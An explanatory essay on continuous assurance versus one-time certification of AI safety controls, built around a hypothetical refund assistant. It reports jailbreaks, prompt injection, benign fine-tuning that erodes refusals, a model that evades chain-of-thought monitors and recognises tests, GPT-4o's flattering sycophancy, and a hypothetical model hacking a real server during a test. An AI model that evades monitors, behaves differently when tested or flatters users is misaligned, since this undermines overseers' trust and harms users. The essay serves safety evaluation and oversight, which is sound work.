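# Continuous assurance and one-time certification of AI safety controls

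## What safety controls, audits and certificates are

A safety control is anything that prevents, limits or detects harmful behaviour by an AI system. Companies test their controls, usually before release, and then rely on them for months or years. They can justify that reliance in two broad ways. In one-time certification, an outside body assesses the system once and issues a statement that it met certain requirements. In continuous assurance, the company and its checkers keep measuring, and they test again when something changes. Most real arrangements fall somewhere between the two, and people disagree about where they should fall. Accountants, engineers and standards bodies have used the terms in this debate for decades, but not always in the same sense.

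### A support assistant and its controls

In a hypothetical example, an online shop has put an AI assistant in charge of customer support. The assistant runs on a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce replies), which the shop rents from an AI company. It answers questions, looks up orders and can issue refunds. Most customers who ask for a refund are owed one, but some are lying, and a few will try to persuade the assistant to refund things they never bought.

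Five controls stand in their way. The first is a trained refusal. The model's developer trained it to decline certain requests, such as a customer openly asking for help faking a photograph of a broken vase. This is a tendency more than a rule, and the same request in different words may succeed. The second is an input filter, a separate, smaller program that scores each message for signs of fraud before it reaches the model and blocks it if the score passes a threshold. The third is a permission limit on the shop's payment server, which rejects every refund above $500. Clever wording can't get around this limit, because the server doesn't receive the conversation. The fourth is human approval, which requires an employee to review and decide on refunds of more than $50 and up to $500. The fifth is a monitor that counts refunds by the hour and alerts staff when the number jumps. It doesn't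 stop payments, but it helps staff notice a problem sooner.

Suppose that on 3 March the shop sends 1,000 scripted fraudulent requests through the whole arrangement. The filter blocks 900 of them. The model refuses 90 of the remaining 100 and tries to issue refunds for the other ten. The employee on duty rejects the four refunds that exceed $50. The shop pays the other six, each for $50 or less, so the fraud succeeds in 0.6% of attempts and costs the shop at most $300.

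Now the shop gets tired of the approval queue and raises the threshold for human approval from $50 to $500. The model and the filter stay the same. If the same attacks get past them, ten payments go out instead of six, and the possible loss rises from $300 to $2,300.

A test of the model alone would have missed this. Assurance needs to cover the configuration, which is everything that determines how the deployed system behaves. The shop's configuration consists of the model version, the system prompt (the standing instructions that the shop gives the model), the filter and its threshold, the tools and permissions, and the order data that the assistant can read. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), a specification from a European standards body, defines a model as one technical component within an AI system. *Auditing of AI* (2024) treats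 the AI system itself as a component of a larger arrangement of people and technology. That arrangement includes the employee who rejected four refunds on 3 March and on whom the 0.6% figure depends.

### Evidence, safety cases and certificates

Evidence is a dated result about a stated configuration, such as the result of 3 March. Reports from red teams (people a company asks to attack its own system) and operating logs are also evidence. A claim like "our assistant stops 99.4% of fraud" is advertising if it doesn't give the date and configuration.

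To decide whether a system is safe enough to use, the shop needs an argument as well as test results. Engineers call the written version a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The developer has the burden of proof, so the system counts as unsafe until the developer has argued convincingly that it is safe. A safety case needs an objective, which for the shop might be that fewer than 1% of fraudulent requests end in a payment. It also needs an argument for why the controls together achieve this, evidence such as the March test, and a scope that states the conditions under which the argument holds.

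Over time, scope becomes the most important part of a safety case. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for a far more powerful system, and define unacceptable risk as at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. Their scope covers who can access the model and a monitor that flags suspected misuse to staff. It also includes a margin for improvement after release, such as a year's expected gains from better prompting and supporting software. If the gains exceed that margin, the developer has to prepare a new case. Critics say safety cases give false comfort because good ones are so hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

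An audit examines whether a system or an organisation meets stated criteria. ISO (2025), the international standards body, classifies such checks in its draft guidelines on assessment schemes by the checker's relation to what is being examined. A check is first-party if the shop examines its own assistant or hires a consultant to do so under its control. It is second-party if a retail chain examines the assistant because it wants to buy it. It is third-party if the body doing the check is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the product.

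Certification is a formal statement by an independent body, issued after a third-party check, that an object has been shown to fulfil stated requirements. When the provider issues that statement about its own product, ISO calls it a "declaration". Conformity assessment is the broader term for demonstrating that requirements are met, whoever does it. The European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk AI system goes on the market, but it does not always require certification. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that providers of high-risk systems used in education or employment follow an internal procedure that involves no outside body.

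### From the yearly audit to the daily one

Everything described so far can be done just once. The idea of continuous auditing came from accounting, where researchers began to propose automatic audit checks in the late 1980s. AT&T Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company, developed one of the early systems for the company's internal auditors. Bell Labs lists a 1989 paper about it, *Continuous Process Audit System*, and Vasarhelyi and Halper's journal article *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* followed in 1991. They were dealing with large billing systems that had gone paperless and ran in real time, so traditional audits no longer suited them.

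*The CPAS / CCM experiences* (Vasarhelyi, 1996) describes how the system sent copies of routine management reports over a network to a separate audit workstation, which extracted figures such as the number of bills due and the total dollars billed. The workstation then compared the figures with standards and with each other. One rule was that dollars billed should equal the value of invoices received, minus those that failed checks, plus or minus the change in invoices held back. If the figures differed too much from what was expected, the system raised an alarm. Alarms had several grades, from a fault in the audit software itself to a warning for top management. The system ran tests every day that auditors would normally have run once a year.

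The approach cost more to start than an ordinary audit, and Vasarhelyi thought that most organisations probably lacked the data and experience to set the alarm thresholds well. The second problem is worse for AI. A billing system's totals can be checked against an equation, but the shop has no equation for how many of last night's refunds went to liars, so its alarms have to rely on indirect signs, such as a sudden rise in the refund count.

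In *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence*, Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki (2022) extended continuous auditing to AI, arguing that systems that learn and adapt are hard to audit periodically. They describe a nearly real-time electronic tool that supports auditors by automatically checking an AI system against norms and standards. ETSI has since written an assessment method based on continuous auditing.

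Companies also monitor their own systems continuously, which is easy to confuse with auditing. *Continuous Auditing and Monitoring*, a 2025 guide from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's membership body, separates the two by who does the work. Management does continuous monitoring. At the shop, the support manager checks the refund count and the share of messages that the filter blocks, and she acts when they look wrong. Continuous auditing is done by the internal auditors, who do not answer for the support desk's results. Every night their script might read the refund limit from the payment server and compare it with the $500 baseline. If the limit has changed, the auditors find out whether anyone authorised the change and whether it was appropriate. This can give earlier warning than the refund figures, because, as the IIA notes, computer controls often degrade before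 errors show up in the data.

The auditors also test the monitoring itself. They check which anomalies the manager found, what she did about them, and who can change the alarm settings. The IIA uses "continuous assurance" to mean this testing together with the continuous auditing. The better the manager's monitoring, the less the auditors need to duplicate it. They should not take it over, though, because they would then be judging their own work. In AI safety, the term has a somewhat wider meaning, which is keeping a safety claim and its evidence current through monitoring, retests after changes, and independent checks. For example, the shop might rerun its 1,000 fraudulent requests after every change to the approval threshold.

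"Continuous" assurance rarely means checking every second. The IIA suggests running a test for duplicate invoices daily but a scan for missing software patches monthly, with the frequency depending on the level of risk and the pace of the business. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes a similar mixture for the companies that build the most advanced models, with yearly reviews of structure, more frequent audits of the fastest-changing risks, and continuous monitoring of system-level controls where automation can spare staff repeated requests for logs and reports. Continuous monitoring provides more up-to-date assurance, but it costs money to build and maintain, and too few internal auditors have the technical skills to use it.

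### The inference behind a certificate

Anyone who relies on a certificate after the day of the assessment is making an inference, whether they notice it or not:

1. Configuration *v* met requirement *R* at time *t*.
2. Nothing relevant to *R* has changed since *t*.
3. Therefore *R* still holds.

For the shop, *v* is the March configuration, *t* is 3 March, and *R* is the requirement that fewer than 1% of fraudulent requests end in a payment. The test gave 0.6%, so the first premise looks sound. After the shop raised the approval threshold, ten in 1,000 fraudulent requests ended in a payment, which is exactly 1%, so the assistant no longer meets *R*. A certificate issued in March would still be accurate, because the March configuration did meet the requirement in March.

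The first premise can also be false. A thousand scripted attacks are only a sample, and real fraudsters may use better ones. But both approaches share this problem, since repeating a bad test more often doesn't fix it. The dispute between one-time certification and continuous assurance is about how long the second premise stays true and who has to check it.

Standards bodies have long known that a certified object can change after it is assessed. ISO lets a certificate carry an expiry date, after which the holder needs a new assessment. Alternatively, the certifier can keep the certificate valid by repeating some of its checks at intervals. ISO calls this surveillance and links it to objects that "can change significantly over time". A scheme can also set how far a product may change before it must be reassessed. ISO's simplest type of product certification has no surveillance. The certifier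 tests samples and certifies the type, but its statement does not cover items made later, so the manufacturer has to vouch for those.

Software should do better than factory goods here, because a copy is identical to the original. If the shop could freeze its whole configuration, the inside of the system would be the same next year as on 3 March, and its certificate would go out of date slowly. But the shop can't freeze everything, because it rents the model from a company that may replace it, its own staff edit the prompt, and some changes happen without anyone recording a new version (engineers call this drift). The fraudsters also learn, and they are as relevant to *R* as anything on the server.

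Much therefore depends on which changes count as "relevant". A new greeting in the chat window almost certainly doesn't matter, while a higher approval threshold clearly does. The shop can't tell whether a new version of the model matters until it runs the thousand requests again.

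## How changes to the AI system weaken its safety controls

Suppose the shop wants its assistant to sound more like its best support agents. It trains the model a little further on a few thousand harmless old chats (fine-tuning). The replies get warmer, but the assistant may also start to go along with requests that it refused in March, even though nobody changed the refund rules and none of the chats mentions fraud.

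### Fine-tuning and trained refusals

Qi and colleagues described this side effect in 2023, and researchers have since measured it on many more models. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models whose weights anyone can download. They used five ordinary datasets, of which three contained general instructions or coding tasks with answers and two contained maths word problems and medical questions. They trained each version for only 200 steps, then sent it 288 harmful requests and counted how many it complied with.

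Compliance rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, complied with 0.7% of the requests before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on instruction data, it complied with 34% to 59% when the researchers trained only a small add-on to the model, and with 54% to 84% when they trained the whole model. The original model declined to explain how to rob a bank. A version trained on 1,600 harmless instructions began its answer with a plan for the robbery, while a version trained on the same amount of maths still declined.

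Maths training is not always safe. In one of the eight models, OLMo-2-13B, it raised compliance by 23 to 35 points. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports a substantial loss of safety after maths training in two small models, including the same Llama model whose refusals survived it in Cao's runs. Differences in the training recipe may explain the conflict. Chance also affects the results. When Cao and colleagues repeated a run and changed only the random seed, compliance differed by as much as 26 points, so two developers could follow identical instructions and end up with noticeably different assistants.

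Screening the training data may not prevent this damage either. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier work by He and colleagues, who found harmless examples that resemble harmful ones inside the model and showed that training on them weakens safety. Removing such examples would be a simple fix if they caused most of the damage. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Safety Routing Breaks* by comparing random examples with those that pulled hardest against the safety training and those that pulled least. All three sets damaged refusals to a similar degree. In the worst case, a model that had refused nearly everything gave unsafe answers to 85.7% of harmful requests after training on 100 harmless examples.

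The same amount of training lowered accuracy on a science quiz by only about 10%. A company that checks whether its fine-tuned model still does its job would notice that drop, but the much larger loss of safety would show up only if someone sent the harmful requests again. Once noticed, the damage takes little work to repair. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with a few safety examples, and could halve the rate of unsafe answers without any training by starting the model's reply with a fixed refusal phrase.

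In March, the shop's filter let through 100 of the 1,000 fraudulent requests, and the model refused 90 of those. Suppose fine-tuning reduces the model's refusals to 50, so that it attempts 50 refunds instead of ten. If four in ten still exceed $50, as they did in March, and the employee rejects them, the shop makes 30 fraudulent payments. That is 3% of the fraudulent requests, against a limit of 1%, even though the filter, the permission limit and the employee all perform exactly as before.

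These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, which are small compared with the leading commercial ones. Size may help a little, since within the Qwen family, the fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter versions with weakened refusals complied with 13% to 22% of harmful requests, compared with 23% to 34% for the 8-billion-parameter ones. But customers often use a model other than the developer's most visible one. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that developers also run preview builds, internal models and versions fine-tuned for particular customers. Even an accurate audit of the main product can therefore leave a customer with no information about the fine-tuned version it uses.

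### A new model behind the old controls

Developers also replace the whole model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how a new version can lose a control without any visible effect on the finished product. SecureBio tests AI models for biological misuse, and OpenAI gave it early access to GPT-6.2 Astra in October 2026. In one test, SecureBio asks the model to help get synthetic DNA orders past screening software. Earlier pre-release models had refused every time, even with OpenAI's separate biology filters off. An early variant of the new model refused only 2.1% of the requests.

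SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI sent an updated variant that refused every request. The public release followed on 17 November. Throughout this period, filters blocked every request to the variants with full production safeguards.

Anyone who tested only the complete product would therefore have recorded 100% before and after the fix, and missed the failed layer. In the shop's case, the test missed a change in the approval threshold because it covered only the model. The layer matters because, as SecureBio notes, attackers may get past filters and developers may turn them off for trusted customers. To find out whether its backup works, a company has to test it with the main control off.

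Monitors also depend on the model. Some read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, for signs that it is planning something it shouldn't. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) as reporting that the new model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitors in some tests and showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested.

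Upgrading a model can make one monitor less effective and another more effective, even if neither monitor is changed. In its September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But monitors that looked only at the model's actions did better than before, according to the news site Forkast.

A model's awareness of tests weakens the evidence about its safety controls rather than the controls themselves. A test score is useful only if the model behaves similarly in use. If a new version recognises tests more often but gets the same score as the old one, that score is weaker evidence of how the model behaves outside tests. Mowshowitz goes further and reads similar scores on OpenAI's alignment tests as a sign that the company is losing ground. That is possible, but a model that recognises a test might behave just as well outside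 it, and the scores can't show whether it does. OpenAI says evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can show.

### Configuration drift

Even if the model stays exactly the same, the system around it changes all the time. Brundage and colleagues list the parts that can alter its behaviour and risk:

- system prompts, input and output filters, and monitoring thresholds
- routing, which decides which of several models handles a request
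- retrieval sources, such as search engines and databases that the system reads while it works
- tools, memory, rate limits and personalisation for individual users
- features of the user interface, the way the public programming interface works, and any processing of the output afterwards

A company might turn on one new tool, relax a filter threshold, or change the routing for some users at certain times of day. Any of these changes can materially affect how easily people misuse the system or how likely it is to fail, even though none of them looks like a new product. Brundage and colleagues call this problem "configuration drift". Their term covers deliberate changes as well as unrecorded ones, so it is broader than engineers' usual meaning of "drift".

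The mistake, in their account, is to treat a test of one configuration as a test of the deployed system. The deployed configuration may change after the test, or it may never have matched the tested one, for instance because the testers worked on a staging copy (a private version for trying things out).

Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, failed in the first way twice in 2025. On 14 May, an employee changed its system prompt to dictate an answer on a political subject, and Grok began posting about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. xAI said the change was unauthorised and had skipped the normal code review, according to BetaNews' *Elon Musk's xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated*. The Decoder (2025), a technology news site, notes that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February.

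xAI's review of changes failed in May because an employee could get around it. No test of the model could have caught the new instruction, since it came from outside the model. xAI promised tighter procedures and began to publish Grok's prompts.

Grok had a worse safety failure less than eight weeks later, on 8 July, when it posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, xAI said that an outdated instruction had been mistakenly included in the prompt and made the bot mirror the tone of posts on X, including extremist ones. The faulty update was live for 16 hours, and xAI said that it had nothing to do with the underlying language model. The incident shows that publishing the prompt, the remedy from May, is not enough, because someone still has to test how the system behaves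 with it.

Safety controls can also fail without any change to the AI system. Suppose a company is testing how well a model can break into computers. The testers tell the model that everything it encounters is a simulation, and they believe the test machines are not connected to the internet. But someone has misconfigured the network, and the model breaks into a real company's server.

In this hypothetical case, the testers rely on the test environment being isolated from real systems, but it never was. Because they have told the model that it is in a test, it may treat real systems as part of the exercise. This differs from the usual worry that a model will behave better than it otherwise would because it recognises a test. Checking the network connection directly before each test would protect outsiders better than any test score.

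### Changed data and suppliers who keep the name

A system can also change without the company editing anything, because it reads material that other people write. In July 2025, for example, users who asked Grok 4 for its surname could get the answer "Hitler". The model had no surname, so it searched the internet, where its own "MechaHitler" posts had become a popular joke. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, reported that xAI fixed this by adding a line to the prompt telling Grok not to trust outside sources about its identity and to avoid searching for them.

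The same question would presumably have been harmless a week before the posts went viral. No earlier test could have found the bad answer, because the page that caused it didn't exist yet. The surname was mostly an embarrassment, so this case is more a quality problem than a safety problem, but the same mechanism can cause worse failures.

The shop can have both kinds of problem. If it cuts its refund period from 60 days to 30 but doesn't update its help page, the assistant gives customers wrong answers. This annoys people, but no safety control has failed. If the order database stops marking orders as refunded, though, a customer can claim the same $40 twice. The second claim looks like an honest request, so the filter passes it and the model has no reason to refuse it. The amount is also too small to require human approval. The shop has lost a check against double payment, although it may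 never have thought of the refund marks as a safety control.

Suppliers can change the model itself without changing its name. In 2026 OpenAI published *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, which reports new safety tests for an updated GPT-5.6. That is better than a silent update, but customers still have to check whether the tests fit their own use. OpenAI ran the tests at the lowest reasoning settings because most people use the model that way, so the results may not apply to a customer that runs it at a higher setting. As of December 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues, companies frequently updated their systems without giving third parties access for a new risk assessment.

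In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT without changing its name, and the model began to flatter users and agree with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. Tests of GPT-4o from a month earlier did not cover the updated model.

OpenAI later attributed the problem to changes in the reward signals, the scores that steer a model during training, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, since people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

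OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in a comparison trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, had said that the model felt slightly off. Willison (2025) argued that the company's biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and the user trial over those testers. He seems right, although it is hard to justify delaying a release because a model feels slightly off. The user trial was more deeply flawed because it measured whether people liked the answers. Flattery is an effective way to make people like an answer, so the model's flattery partly explained the good result.

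OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model sycophantic, is hard to classify as either a safety problem or a quality problem. OpenAI traced the sycophancy to training rather than to a failed refusal or a broken filter, and most of what users noticed was irritating flattery. But the update did weaken a check on the model's behaviour, and a chatbot that praises a user's worst idea can do real harm. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday night to reduce the harm and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

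### Learning during deployment

OpenAI could go back because it had a previous version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would happen without such clear versions. Today a developer trains a model, freezes its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), has it evaluated and then releases it. The evaluation is useful only because the weights are frozen, so that the model a government institute tests and reports on is the same one the public then uses.

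With continual learning, a model's weights keep changing while people use it. The institute's report describes the model as it was when tested, but people are using a model that has since changed. It also isn't obvious when a new version begins and someone should repeat the tests.

Learning that changes a model's weights differs from the memory features that many chatbots have. A chatbot that recalls a customer's name looks up stored text without changing its weights. If the stored text causes trouble, the company can delete it. Nobody knows how to remove a harmful behavior from the weights as reliably. New learning can also overwrite the model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, because that tendency is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned.

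The Oxford essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from its users' reactions. When it refuses to help with something that looks like an attack, the user replies that he is a security professional and needs it for his work, which is usually true. Over thousands of such conversations, the assistant learns that people who object to a refusal tend to be legitimate, and it refuses less and less, even though no one has tried to weaken it. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings in GPT-4o suggests that this mechanism is realistic, since that attempt to please users also weakened something that had restrained the model's behavior. Unlike the assistant's gradual change, OpenAI's came in a single step that the company could see and reverse.

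If a model learns from live use, a company could save its weights every night and test that fixed copy, but the test could easily come too late. In the fine-tuning runs by Cao and colleagues that ended with weakened refusals, harmful compliance had typically risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points after an eighth of the training, about 200 examples in most runs. A popular assistant could have that many conversations in minutes, though live learning may have a milder effect than the fine-tuning in those experiments. If the company tested the live model instead, the model would also learn from the tests, and may get better at passing them without becoming any safer.

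The essay therefore expresses hope that researchers will be able to check the model's inner workings directly. They would check whether the parts that produce refusals are still intact, instead of sending the model thousands of harmful requests.

Cao and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in each original model, and applied the same probes to every fine-tuned version. At the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the user's request, the probes worked almost perfectly in all 138 versions, even in one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. The internal activity still indicated that a request was harmful, but this no longer led to a refusal. A monitor that read only the activity at that token would therefore have reported no problem. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*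 (2026) found that models that process sound can also retain this information while failing to refuse.

The results differed a few tokens later, just before the answer begins. There the probes missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusals, and the signal had faded more in versions that complied more. A check at that position could have given a useful warning, but only if someone already knew to look there.

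In a January 2026 essay, the Oxford group wrote that continual learning had not yet reached the leading models at scale and seemed some way off. The group suggested limiting how far a model may move from its tested state, logging what it learns, and separating the parts that learn from the parts that hold its safety training, but acknowledged that none of these measures was fully developed.

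## How an unchanged control loses force as attackers, users and rules change

Suppose the shop does freeze its assistant, keeping the same model, prompt, filter and $50 approval threshold in September as on 3 March. In March the filter blocked 900 of the 1,000 fraudulent requests. Since then fraudsters have told each other which wordings get through, and it now blocks only 800 in 1,000. The model still refuses nine in ten of the rest, which leaves 20 attempted refunds. The employee still rejects the four in ten that exceed $50, and the shop pays the other 12. That is 1.2% of the fraudulent requests, above the 1% limit.

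### Vassilev's theorem

Vassilev (2026) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, that some prompts will get past any set of guardrails (an AI system's filters, refusals and other restrictions). The logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved. Vassilev extends this theorem by treating guardrails as a set of rules of this kind.

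NIST, the US standards agency where Vassilev works, announced the proof on 9 June 2026 and presented it as support for replacing "one and done" security with continuous monitoring and updating. Vassilev recommends that companies keep attacking their own systems, update the guardrails whenever they find a new attack, and prepare to recover quickly when an outsider's attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding new attacks take more resources than attackers have.

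This is good advice, but the proof doesn't establish it. Vassilev builds on a 1974 version of Gödel's theorem by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the shortest program that can print a given text. A short program can print "ab" a million times, while a million random letters need a program about as long as the letters themselves. The argument has four steps:

1. Take all the prompts that a policy blocks. If prompts can be any length, there are infinitely many, because anyone can make a blocked prompt longer by adding harmless words.
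2. Choose a large number *n*. Only finitely many programs are *n* bits long or shorter, and each prints at most one prompt. For infinitely many blocked prompts *x*, it is therefore true that every program that prints *x* is longer than *n* bits.
3. Write a program that searches through the blocked prompts and all possible proofs until the checker (the guardrails, treated as a program that verifies proofs) accepts a proof of such a statement. The program then prints that prompt. It needs only about log₂ *n* bits to store *n*, and the rest of it has a fixed length, so for large *n* the whole program is much shorter than *n* bits.
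4. If the search ever succeeded, a program shorter than *n* bits would print *x*, even though the checker had accepted a proof that no such program exists. The checker accepts only true statements, so the search never succeeds, and it can't verify any of the truths in step 2.

The unprovable truths are about the length of programs, not whether a prompt is harmful, and the policy already blocks every prompt in the proof. A filter can block a message without any information about the shortest program that prints it.

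A filter that blocks every message is a counterexample to the conclusion Vassilev draws from the theorem, that some adversarial prompts evade any policy. The filter blocks infinitely many prompts, so all four steps apply to it, and there are truths about program length that it can't verify. The theorem therefore holds for this filter, but no attack gets past it.

Such a filter is useless and might even be dangerous, since it would also stop a customer from reporting that a heater had caught fire. But the shop's $500 limit on refunds is useful, and clever wording can't get around it either, because the payment server never receives the conversation.

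Vassilev also offers a version of the argument for real models, which accept only a limited amount of text. The same objection applies, and the limit helps the defender in principle, because a complete list of possible prompts, each marked "allow" or "block", would be a perfect filter. Nobody could build that list, and Vassilev points out that there aren't enough resources on Earth to test every prompt that fits, but this is a practical obstacle that doesn't depend on Gödel's work.

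### Theorems about filters

Other impossibility results come closer to what NIST needs. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) finds that a guard that sees the prompt can enforce a policy without error only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some program could always work out the right answer. A refund limit easily meets this condition, but a rule about what code in a model's answers would do when run generally doesn't.

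In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) require that a filter usually let innocent prompts pass, which rules out a filter that blocks everything. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool that hides a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. A powerful model can do that computation, but a filter that runs in much less time can't, so it can't distinguish a prompt with a hidden harmful instruction from an innocent one.

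This shows that a filter can fail, but the proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist and that the filter is much faster than the model. It also uses a model that Ball and colleagues constructed for the purpose and themselves call contrived. They proved that for some models every fast prompt filter fails, but not that the shop's model is one of them. They argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often foreshadowed real attacks, and cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain.

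None of these theorems involves the passage of time. A message that gets past a frozen filter in September would also have got past it in March, but nobody had found it yet. The better theorems are a reason not to certify a general-purpose filter as unbreakable. A company can't use them to decide whether to retest every week or every year, because that depends on how fast people find and share attacks, which can be learned only from experience.

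### How long safeguards have held

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest measurement of one control over time. The control was a detector for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help its safety training should prevent. The researchers used 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests from February to December 2023. They trained the detector on the first month of data and then left it unchanged. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

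Weekly retraining prevented nearly all of this decline. Over the whole period, the retrained detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks and the unchanged one missed about 4%, when both wrongly flagged one in 1,000 ordinary requests. Nobody had to label the new messages, because the detector was retrained on its own classifications. In the last month of data, a detector retrained monthly did just as well as the one retrained weekly.

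Retraining worked because the attacks changed gradually. When Piet and colleagues tried two kinds of computer-generated attack that were missing from the training data, the retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the attempts that produced harmful answers. A control with an excellent record can still miss most attacks of a new kind. The study may also understate the problem, since it assumes that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it.

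Newer figures mostly measure how much work an attack takes. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported finding universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests, for every system it tested. An expert needed ten minutes to get help with biological misuse from one system and more than seven hours from another released six months later.

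That comparison shows newer safeguards getting stronger. It doesn't show an old one getting weaker, but it suggests why that happens. The ten-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, whereas the seven-hour attack had to be new. If someone publishes the seven-hour attack, the next attacker may need only minutes, and a report that rates the safeguard at seven hours will be out of date.

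Progress has also been uneven. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and the institute often found it much easier to get systems to help with other kinds of misuse than with biological misuse. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

In 2026 the institute tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds, and OpenAI improved the safeguards in response. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the testers found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round, often within hours. Real attackers would probably need longer, because they lack the help the testers had, including the exact wording of the policy and live feedback on how the filters classified each message. By the release in July, OpenAI had worked to fix the reported jailbreaks,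 but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks used more than 700,000 GPU hours. The best universal jailbreak it found had a 10% success rate on a hacking benchmark. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the rate fell to 0%, but that result covers only that one attack. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes both reruns of jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and new rounds with its latest attack programs. The reruns check that known weaknesses are still fixed, and the new rounds look for others.

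Fixed sets of known attacks become less informative as models improve. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack in one of OpenAI's tests of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. It scored 91% on stronger versions aimed at search and at calls to other software, so a company that ran only the first test would have had no failures to learn from.

An attacker's chance of success also rises with the number of attempts. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) puts a sophisticated attacker's chance of getting past safeguards within ten attempts at about half. If the attempts were independent, each would have about a 7% chance of success. On the same assumption, a fraudster who made 100 requests at the shop's March success rate of 0.6% would have a 45% chance of getting at least one payment. Real attackers learn from their failures,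 so their chances may rise faster.

### New users and new uses

Honest customers change too. Suppose the shop starts selling in Poland, but its filter learned to recognise fraud from English messages. The filter may let Polish fraudsters through or block Polish customers who are owed a refund. The March test measured neither error, because all 1,000 requests were in English.

A filter may also be unable to read a language or code that the more capable model it protects understands, as the AI Security Institute warns. This resembles the imbalance in Ball and colleagues' proof, but doesn't require cryptography.

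People also start using systems in ways that companies did not test. The institute reports that more than a third of UK citizens have used AI for emotional support or social interaction, and that people increasingly entrust AI agents with high-stakes tasks such as transferring assets. A chatbot's record of refusing to help with weapons is poor evidence of how it treats a lonely person.

OpenAI tries to account for real use by replaying past conversations with a new model. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it had the model rewrite the last reply in past GPT-5.5 conversations and graded the results automatically. It forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. When OpenAI checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2.

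That check leaves out errors caused by changes in what users ask, because the simulated and real replies came from the same body of conversations. OpenAI acknowledges that such changes can make its forecasts less accurate, though it says the forecasts still correlate highly with what happens after release. Companies can at least measure how much the mix of inputs has changed, for example with the population stability index, which compares the distributions at two dates.

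### New rules and new knowledge

Piet and colleagues assume that the mix of messages changes while the correct verdict on each message stays the same. But a new policy or law can change the correct verdict.

*Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) describes a stricter rule for accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk. GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of potentially risky requests for cybersecurity help from these accounts. An answer to a borderline question that would pass under the ordinary rule now counts as a failure if it goes to one of them. Any test that graded such answers under the ordinary rule therefore measures compliance with a rule that no longer applies to these accounts.

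OpenAI introduced this rule along with a new model, which needed new tests anyway. The danger is greater when a company or a legislature changes the rules for a system already in use, because there is no software update to prompt a retest. Suppose a new law entitles every customer to have a person review a refused refund. The filter that blocked 900 requests in March seemed to be working well, but the company may now be breaking the law each time the filter blocks one.

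Rule changes also make it harder to track a control's performance over the years. In July 2026 OpenAI merged its hate and harassment tests into one, and warned that scores in older reports were generally not comparable with the new ones because its policies, grading and datasets had changed. A higher score after such changes might reflect either a safer model or an easier test.

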